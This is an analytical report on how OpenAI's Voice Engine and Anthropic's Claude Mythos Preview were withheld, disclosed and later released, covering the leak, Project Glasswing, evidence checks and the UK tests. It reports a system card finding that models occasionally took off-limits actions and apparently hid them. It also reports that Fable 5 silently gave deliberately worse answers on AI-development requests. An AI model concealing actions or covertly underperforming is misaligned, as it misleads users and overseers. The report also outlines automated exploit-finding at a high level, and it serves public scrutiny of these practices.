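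OpenAI also set out two conditions for any broad release of such technology, by itself or others. Services should verify that speakers are knowingly adding their own voices, and a "no-go" list should block voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI did not specify how reliable either check had to be, but outsiders could still judge these conditions more easily than its condition for GPT-4, which was the company's own confidence.

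The post was partly an advertisement, and OpenAI described the partners' uses at length before it came to the risks. But it also asked society to prepare in four ways:

- Banks and others should phase out voice recognition as a security check for accounts and sensitive information.
- Governments and others should explore policies to protect people's voices from misuse in AI.
- The public should learn what AI can do, including that its output may be deceptive.
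- Developers should speed up work on tracing the origin of audio and video, so that people know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.

OpenAI argued that, whether or not it ever released Voice Engine widely, people needed to understand where the technology was heading. This is the opposite of the reasoning behind the quiet delays, and the difference makes some sense. A bank warned about voice cloning can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, but a warning in 2022 that a better chatbot was coming would have been harder to act on. OpenAI also had less of a lead to conceal, because other companies were already working with synthetic voices.

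Within five days of the announcement, Wright (2024) had gathered outside experts' views for the marketing magazine *The Drum* in *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI’s Voice Engine*. Some preparation had started before OpenAI asked for it. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that the US Federal Communications Commission had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February.

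OpenAI began showing Voice Engine to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023, according to its follow-up post of 7 June 2024, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. The public, including voters and bank customers, did not learn of it until March 2024, already in an election year. The public warning therefore came before any general release, but months after OpenAI and some officials knew about the technology.

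OpenAI also gave no timetable in its March post, so a bank had to guess how long it had to replace voice checks. Had the bank received a report of a software flaw, it would normally have known when the details would become public. In June OpenAI wrote only that Voice Engine was "not widely available yet". It promised to limit GPT-4o, a newer model that handles speech directly, to preset voices as well. The *GPT-4o System Card* listed unauthorised voice generation among the risks OpenAI had tested and built safeguards against. In March 2025, a year after the announcement, OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that it was still testing Voice Engine with a limited set of trusted partners.

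## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: how the withheld model was made public

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview and published a system card of more than 240 pages along with three other documents. Its staff had already been using the model for six weeks, and the public had first learned of it from a leak 12 days before the announcement. Anthropic had explained its 2022 delay of the first Claude, a far weaker model, in two sentences, months after the decision.

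| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic gives its staff wide access to an early version | 0 |
| 26 March | *Fortune* reports a leaked draft, and Anthropic confirms that the model exists | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and says it will not release it generally | 42 |
| 22 May | Anthropic publishes its first figures on flaws found and fixed | 87 |
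| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 98 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards | 105 |

Ordinary customers therefore waited 63 days after the announcement for a model of this strength. OpenAI had withheld its largest GPT-2 for 264.

### The leak

Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in a data store that anyone could search. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company's blog software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to view. Anthropic closed the store after *Fortune* alerted it, and blamed human error.

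In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. It planned to give some organisations early access so they could strengthen their code first. Anthropic also wrote that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release.

Anthropic's statement to *Fortune* gave much less detail than the draft. A spokesperson called the model "a step change", mentioned advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity, and said the company was being deliberate about how it released the model. They also described trials with a small group of early customers as standard industry practice. Readers had to rely on the draft, which Anthropic had not chosen to publish, to learn why the model might be dangerous.

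The draft had headings and a publication date, so Anthropic was evidently preparing an announcement. The leak may have brought it forward, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. The draft also counts in Anthropic's favour, because it shows that the company had planned to help defenders first even before the leak revealed the model.

Anthropic wrote in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks and that the company had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials.

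### What Anthropic published on 7 April

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) was the company's first for a model it was not making generally available. It covers the model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour, possible welfare and scores on standard tests. Anthropic wrote that the model was its best-behaved so far by essentially all available measures, but that on rare occasions its models had taken actions that were clearly off limits and, even more rarely, had seemed to hide them. The company also admitted finding oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

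A separate alignment risk update assessed the risk that the model would act against Anthropic's wishes while employees relied on it and gave it access to sensitive systems. The company judged this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It published the assessment six weeks after its staff started using the model, too late for outsiders to question that step.

The technical evidence on hacking appeared in a blog post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote either a bug report with a sample attack or a statement that it had found nothing. The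 researchers ran many copies of the model at once, each on a different file, and used another copy to discard trivial reports.

This procedure uncovered a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. In a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, compared with two in several hundred attempts by Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

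Carlini and colleagues withheld most of the details because over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To partly remedy this, they published hashes, which are short codes computed from the documents they were keeping private. A hash does not reveal its document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the same. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so the details of a flaw reported on 7 April were due by 20 August.

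| Item | What Anthropic disclosed on 7 April |
|---|---|
| That the model exists | Yes, with the date when internal use began |
| What it can do | Yes, in detail, with most individual flaws kept back |
| Why the company is withholding it | Largely its ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Who has access | Staff, eleven named organisations, more than 40 unnamed ones and some outside testers |
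| What would change the decision | Better safeguards, with no date and no standard for them to meet |

Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI had for GPT-2 or Voice Engine, but its account was weakest on the conditions for release. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but it wanted customers eventually to use "Mythos-class" models, its term for models of similar strength. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try them first on a weaker Opus model. It did not say how reliably the safeguards had to work.

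### The stated reason and the footnote

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because it could find zero-day vulnerabilities and turn them into attacks with almost no human help. A month earlier, Opus 4.6 had been much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that exploitation worried them most in their internal tests. Mythos Preview could turn flaws into usable building blocks and combine them into a complete attack. In the Linux kernel, for example, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

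Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this ability. Carlini and colleagues attribute it to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which other developers are also pursuing. Withholding one model could therefore delay attackers from getting the ability but not prevent it permanently.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, which is its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the company assessed chemical and biological weapons, misbehaving models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It expected the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It assessed hacking in a separate section of the card.

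The decision was therefore discretionary. Anthropic deserves some credit for holding back a product that its own rules apparently allowed it to sell. But a company can reverse such a decision without breaking any rule, and the public had no written threshold for judging either the withholding in April or the release in June. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at least ranks hacking ability, and OpenAI had rated a model "High" in that category in February, as Nolan notes.

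The draft mentioned running costs, which may have been a second motive for restricting the launch. Anthropic did not repeat this remark in the Glasswing announcement, though it set a high price for partners. High costs would have made a restricted launch easier to accept, but they don't explain why Anthropic limited partners to security work, since a company short of computing power could have charged more or capped usage.

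### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders access to the model. The eleven named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could use the model to search their own products and open-source software for vulnerabilities.

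Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model. That would cover roughly 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD search, if its cost was typical. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to publish a report within 90 days on what it had learned.

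Restricted access was meant to give the owners of the most important systems a head start on finding and fixing flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect models like this to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because developers will catch flaws before they ship their code. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. People once feared fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but security teams now depend on them. In the short term, though, attackers might gain more, since they need only one unpatched flaw while defenders must find and fix many, then distribute the repairs.

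Bloomberg News reported that, despite the restriction, a few members of a private Discord channel had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Finding flaws proved easier than the rest of the work. On 22 May an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

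Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures for flaws that the model rated high or critical show how the numbers shrank at each stage:

| Stage, open-source projects, 22 May | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Model reports a flaw | 6,202 |
| Security experts assess it | 1,752 |
| Experts confirm that it is real | 1,587 |
| Experts also confirm the severity | 1,094 |
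| Anthropic reports it to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patch it | 75 |

Experts did not review some of the 530 because maintainers had asked for the reports directly. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counts 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches by the same date.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, it had probably missed some patches that open-source maintainers made without a public notice, and those maintainers were overwhelmed. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while refusing to release details.

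*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines the public ledger in which Anthropic lists the flaws it has reported. By September the company claimed 26,153 findings of all severities. About a tenth had reached a maintainer, and the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, and Garrity could not resolve the discrepancy. Among findings that both the model and maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but he took his figures from Anthropic's records and considers AI tools very useful for finding flaws.

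These low rates mostly concern open-source projects, where volunteers often do the repairs. A large company can assign paid staff to fix its own code, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Anthropic published no total for the flaws its partners had fixed, so these rates may greatly understate how much the head start helped them. For much of the open-source software that everyone shares, the head start had produced a long list of known flaws but few repairs.

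### Who got access and who did not

All eleven named partners were American, and most were very large. Anthropic justified starting with them by arguing that fixing widely used software protects everyone who runs it. For example, a small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, even if the hospital never uses the model. This argument is weaker for software that the hospital's own contractor wrote, which no Glasswing partner had reason to examine. Brett Goldstein argued in the *New York Times* in April that the model left individuals and smaller teams at a disadvantage.

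Three of the partners (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also offered participants paid access to the model through their cloud services, and Google builds competing models. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to include them, given how much of the world's software they maintain. But its announcement did not explain how it chose between applicants or name the 40 further organisations, so outsiders could not check whether commercial ties had influenced its choices.

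Governments and banks abroad had similar complaints. Some European banks had no access, and the French developer Mistral AI began building a model for them. Anthropic also turned down a request from a member of a Chinese think tank. US officials believed Beijing had approved the request, while the Chinese embassy said its government had nothing to do with it. But Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and Canada's minister for AI praised Anthropic for limiting access.

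Independent researchers could not get access just by signing up, which limited how far anyone could test Anthropic's claims. The company did give the model to some outside testers, including government bodies, and maintainers of open-source software could apply through an existing programme.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many were in industries that the first group had largely missed, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce and dangerous tool, but it almost guarantees that small firms will get access last.

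In the same post, the company conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than its 200 or so partners. For the rest, it offered Claude Security, a product that scans code with its publicly available models, and said it would expand a scheme for vetting security professionals. It did not open all of its strongest models to applicants through that scheme until 6 October, six months after the first announcement.

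### What changed between April and June

Anthropic's public statements changed abruptly. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. On 2 June it still said it had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Fable 5 passes each request through classifiers, programs that look for particular kinds of content. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that if a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 handles it instead. On the same day, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview itself never became generally available, which was consistent with the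 literal wording of Anthropic's April statement.

Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told *Fortune* that the company released Fable 5 because it was more confident in its guardrails. It had tested them internally and hired outsiders to attack them, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The classifiers were deliberately strict, and Penn expected them to catch some harmless requests at first. According to early data, at least 95 per cent of sessions ran without a handover to Opus. This shows that the safeguards rarely interrupted customers, but it does not measure how many dangerous requests the safeguards missed.

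The statement of 2 June is hard to reconcile with a release on 9 June. Anthropic may have had the classifiers nearly ready and been waiting for final results. It had told customers in late May to expect Mythos-class models within weeks, which suggests this. It may also have settled for a lower standard than the "highly robust" safeguards it had called for, or it may have had commercial reasons. Nolan points out that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, and a new flagship product would help its sales. None of this proves that Anthropic released the model too early. But outsiders could not settle the question by checking the results against a standard for the safeguards, because Anthropic had never published one.

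Patching cannot have been the main reason for the change. By 9 June, the usual 90 days had run out only for flaws Anthropic had reported by 11 March, nearly four weeks before it announced the project. For most of the other flaws, the public depended on Fable 5's classifiers to stop attackers from using the model against unpatched software.

### After the release

Users soon discovered a restriction unrelated to hacking. When asked for help building advanced AI, Fable 5 gave a deliberately worse answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the new system card, but customers who had not read that long document would not have known. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that developers reacted angrily and that the company quickly changed the behavior. Fable 5 now either refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and it notifies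 the user in both cases. A developer can evidently withhold an ability within a released model, and disclosure in a system card may not reach the people affected.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred everyone who was not a US national, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers and apologised for the disruption in a notice on its launch page. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions. The interruption resulted from a public government order rather than a decision by the developer.

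Anthropic released updated versions of both models in September and again in November. On 6 October it expanded its scheme for security professionals, which has three levels of access, and existing Glasswing members moved to the level called Specialized Access. Two days later it launched a free scanning service for open-source projects that sends maintainers the model's reports without human review. Carlini and colleagues had warned in April that the volume of findings might eventually force Anthropic to relax human review.

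## Whether outsiders could check what was claimed for Mythos Preview

In April 2026 almost nobody could check Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview by buying access and testing it, as anyone can with a generally available model. Anthropic was also withholding the details of its strongest evidence, the software flaws that had not yet been patched. To judge the decision to withhold the model, readers had to rely on the few flaws that programmers had already fixed and on the word of people with access.

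### What Anthropic offered as evidence

Most of the evidence was in the technical post that Carlini and colleagues published on the day of the announcement.

| Evidence | Result | What an outsider could check in April |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on known Firefox flaws | 181 working exploits, against 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 | The flaws, which Mozilla had fixed, but not the model's attempts |
| Crashes in about 1,000 open-source projects | Full control of 10 fully patched programs, against none for Opus 4.6 | Nothing, because Anthropic did not name the programs |
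| Contractors' review of 198 flaw reports | 89 per cent exact agreement with the model's severity rating | Nothing beyond the percentages |
| Flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD | Detailed descriptions | The faulty code and the fixes |
| Hashes of 15 private documents | Documents to follow | Nothing until Anthropic published the documents |

Anthropic qualified the Firefox result in a footnote. The researchers had attacked a test program that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the sandbox that normally confines it or the browser's other defences. These exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. But the experiment repeated one Anthropic had run on Opus 4.6, so the gap between the two models is still informative.

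The patched flaws were easier to check. The one in FreeBSD, an operating system, was 17 years old and let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain file servers. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found it and wrote the attack within several hours, with no human help after the first request. An independent research company had recently shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so the claimed advance was that the model no longer needed that guidance. Programmers could confirm the flaw from the code, but no outsider had watched the model work, and they had to rely on Anthropic's account of how it had done so.

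The post also reported some failures. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model could not exploit any flaw remotely. It found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines but could not turn it into a working attack. These admissions make the account more believable, but they don't show how often the model failed.

### How a hash fixes a claim in time

In April, Anthropic published 15 hashes, also called cryptographic commitments, of documents about browsers, operating systems, a smartphone's lock screen and cryptography libraries.

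Suppose that on 7 April a company writes, "Program X accepts any password longer than 300 characters." It runs the sentence through a public formula that turns any text into a code, gets 4f9a, and publishes only the code. In August, after the flaw is fixed, it publishes the sentence. A reader puts it through the same formula and also gets 4f9a, so the company must have had that sentence in April. If the company had changed 300 to 200, the reader would get an unrelated code, such as c07e. Anthropic's codes were 56 characters long, which makes it practically impossible to find a second text with the same code.

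A hash proves only that somebody had a particular document by a particular date. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the hashed files "could be empty". Once Anthropic publishes a document, other people can test whether the flaw it describes is real, but they cannot tell from the hash whether the model found the flaw unaided or how many attempts failed.

Anthropic later extended the method to findings by all its models, and its public ledger listed 7,349 hashes by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, even if it withdraws the finding (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Without that rule, a company could publish hundreds of hashes and reveal only the findings that turned out well. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared in public.

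On 17 July the post still showed all 15 hashes from April in place of the promised documents. By November the dashboard had published flaws in FreeBSD, the virtual-machine program Firecracker and the cryptography library Botan that closely resemble items from the April list. But the ledger uses a different, longer type of hash, so these entries do not by themselves confirm the earlier commitments.

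### Successes without the failures

A week after the announcement, Bruce Schneier complained that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he asked how often the model had reported flaws in sound code. Researchers had found that similar models could detect nearly every real bug but also invented plausible ones in code that was already fixed. The contractors' 89 per cent measured agreement about how severe a flaw was, not how often the model raised false alarms. Schneier thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but he objected that a private company was deciding alone which systems to defend first, with so little evidence in public.

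Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was more suspicious. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her objecting that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates and did not compare the model with existing automated security tools. She argued that withholding the model helped the company's image and that it "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Some outside testers chosen by Anthropic had the model, but independent experts could not repeat their tests.

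Two hypothetical models show why the number of false alarms matters. Each finds 100 real flaws in the same program, and a skilled reviewer needs two hours to check each report.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 110 | 10,000 |
| Real flaws | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,900 |
| Time to check every report | 220 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Time per real flaw | 2.2 hours | 200 hours |

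Both developers could truthfully announce that their model had found 100 flaws. One full-time reviewer could get through Model A's reports in under six weeks but would need nearly ten years for Model B's. An attacker would also have to pick out the real flaws, so a high rate of false alarms would make a model less dangerous as well as less useful. Mythos Preview's false-alarm rate was therefore relevant to whether Anthropic needed to withhold it.

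The researchers partly answered this objection in their April post. To check memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't, they used a tool that automatically detects whether the error really occurs. They reported no false positives among the memory errors in FFmpeg, a video-processing library. They conceded that no comparably reliable check exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. The objection therefore applies mainly to claims about logic flaws and about whether a real memory error is serious.

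In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, published on his security blog flyingpenguin, Davi Ottenheimer pointed out that the cybersecurity section of the system card contained no count or list of zero-day vulnerabilities and no false-positive rate. The separate technical post included a claim of thousands of serious flaws, but readers still could not calculate what share of all reports were real.

In May, Anthropic reported that outside firms had checked 1,900 of 23,019 candidate flaws and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8 per cent (Help Net Security, *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, 2026). That rate is about as good as Model A's. Ottenheimer objected that such a rate describes only the checked findings. He was right, particularly because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the checked findings were not a random sample. If only half of the 21,119 unchecked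 candidates were real, the overall rate would fall to about 53 per cent.

By November the firms, which Anthropic had engaged, had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those they reviewed. The figures cover Anthropic's other models as well as Mythos Preview, and "confirmed" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of the programme's impact.

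In November the firms gave the same severity rating as the models to 88.0 per cent of 1,868 findings, almost the same share as in April. But they agreed on only 170, or 56 per cent, of the 302 findings that a model had rated critical. In April Carlini and colleagues had estimated from their 198 reports that they would have over a thousand more critical flaws if the results held. At the November rate, reviewers would confirm little more than half of those as critical. Anthropic explains that the firms take account of each project's own severity rules, which the model has no access to.

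### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided the most independent evidence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

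The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks. AISI's range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary IT.

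AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The evaluation also did not test Anthropic's boldest claim, that the model had found unknown flaws in real browsers and operating systems, because the ranges were simulations.

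In May AISI tested a newer version of the model. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. The earlier version had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and with so few attempts the improvement could be chance.

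*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, says that Project Glasswing's partners had received the newer version on 7 April. AISI's first results therefore seem to have understated the capabilities of the model the partners were using. Outside testers of a withheld model depend on the developer to give them the right version, as the Alignment Research Center did with GPT-4.

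AISI also compared Mythos Preview with the trend it had estimated in February, when the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, though AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. These results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance but suggest that its lead over competitors was short.

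### Writing attacks and finding flaws

Epoch AI assesses finding flaws and writing exploits separately, though the publicity often combined them. Later evidence mostly confirmed Anthropic's claim about exploits. Epoch AI's index combines results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

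The intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Outsiders can also check some of the underlying results better than others. The ExploitBench benchmark gives models 41 real vulnerabilities in a JavaScript engine and scores how far they get towards running their own code. Epoch AI could download the full record of other models' attempts, but for the version of Mythos Preview that partners used, it had to take the scores from the benchmark's website.

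Cloudflare, one of the organisations with access to Mythos Preview, ran other leading models through the same set-up. Those models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but generally stopped before combining them into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit. Cloudflare's wording is vague, but its comparison is more useful than most partners' praise because only the model changed.

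The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted newly published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations. The number was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But partners also had Anthropic's credits to spend on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Partners' reports did not settle this. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said the model had found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, reported a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but credited leading models in general, including OpenAI's. The partners were not neutral, because they had chosen to take part and received free use of the model.

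The least favorable result came from curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools. This was close to the comparison with existing tools that Khlaaf had asked for, but it covered only one project, and those tools may already have found most of its vulnerabilities.

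Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. In its view, Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. If that is right, Anthropic's April announcement left out the figure that would have best shown the model's advantage.

### Attempts to match it with other models

Within days of the announcement, the security start-up AISLE claimed that smaller, cheaper models could replicate much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased. On 9 April Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied to AISLE's post on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" (NewsX, 2026).

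According to Epoch AI, AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw that Anthropic has already described is easier than finding it among thousands of files, because the tester knows where to look.

A later experiment came closer to a real search. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) describes how a researcher, clearbluejar, ran a similar procedure on two open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75, and two of the findings matched flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost far more, but it was also far larger. The experiment dealt only with finding flaws and produced no evidence that the models could write the attacks.

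These attempts weaken the impression that AI had only just become able to find serious flaws. Anthropic had not quite claimed that. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 was already finding high- and critical-severity flaws almost everywhere they looked, and they urged defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start with commercially available models.

LeCun's remark is harder to assess because he dismissed the "drama" without saying which claim was false. The public reaction could have been excessive even if Mythos Preview was as capable as Anthropic claimed. Epoch AI did not mention him in its review, but in effect it replied to him by concluding that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'" and would probably force people to patch software much faster if they became widely available. Sceptics could still point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks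 and went on sale without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI attributes part of that match to tests of the early version and to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

### What the June release left unsettled

The release of Fable 5 in June did little to help people test the April claims. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8. Even professional testers therefore could not readily tell which model they were measuring. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100 per cent.

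Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the restricted version, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Most outsiders could not check this claim either. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 21 August that the model was available in Claude Security. That product's customers could now count the false alarms it raised in their own code, though they would be testing Mythos Preview's successor.

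Nobody has yet shown publicly how well Mythos Preview attacks an actively defended network. It is also still unclear whether Schneier was right to expect the model to do best on software like its training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and worse on medical devices, regional banking systems and industrial controls. An attacker who knew one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, while the specialists who defend such systems had no access to the model. The later success on "Cooling Tower" suggests that industrial systems may not be much of an obstacle, but that was one undefended simulation.

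## Anthropic's rules for reporting unreleased models, and Model 2

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day the company gave its staff wide access to Claude Mythos Preview. The new version included rules on when Anthropic must tell the public about models it has not released. Anthropic (2026) presented it partly as a way to make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic can rewrite the policy, but outsiders can compare the rules with what the company did.

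Under these rules, Anthropic has to publish Risk Reports, periodic assessments of the risks from its models. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers several models together, including some that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. In the next one, in August, it revealed an internal model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, a model that only vetted organisations could use.

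### What section 3.1 requires

Under Section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Risk Report must cover every publicly deployed model. It must cover an internally deployed model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic may voluntarily add other models without taking on further duties.

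A footnote limits the relevant risks to those connected with four capability thresholds elsewhere in the policy. Two concern help with making known or novel chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns automating research, and the fourth concerns opportunities for sabotage, which arise when an organisation relies heavily on a model and gives it access to sensitive systems. Hacking has no threshold of its own, although it was Anthropic's main reason for withholding Mythos Preview. Anthropic might therefore keep a model internal purely because it was good at hacking and have no duty under this section to report it.

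| What sets off the duty | Deadline | What Anthropic must publish |
|---|---|---|
| The passage of time | Every three to six months | A Risk Report |
| Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than any in the last Risk Report | On deployment | A discussion of how the model changes the last report's analysis |
| Anthropic determines that an internal model is in scope | Within 30 days | The same kind of discussion |

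The 30 days run from the date Anthropic determines that a model is in scope, not from the model's first use. If employees start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes the determination that day, it must publish by 31 March. If it makes the determination on 1 May, it has until 31 May. Section 3.1 sets no date for the determination, so the company could delay it for months without missing a deadline.

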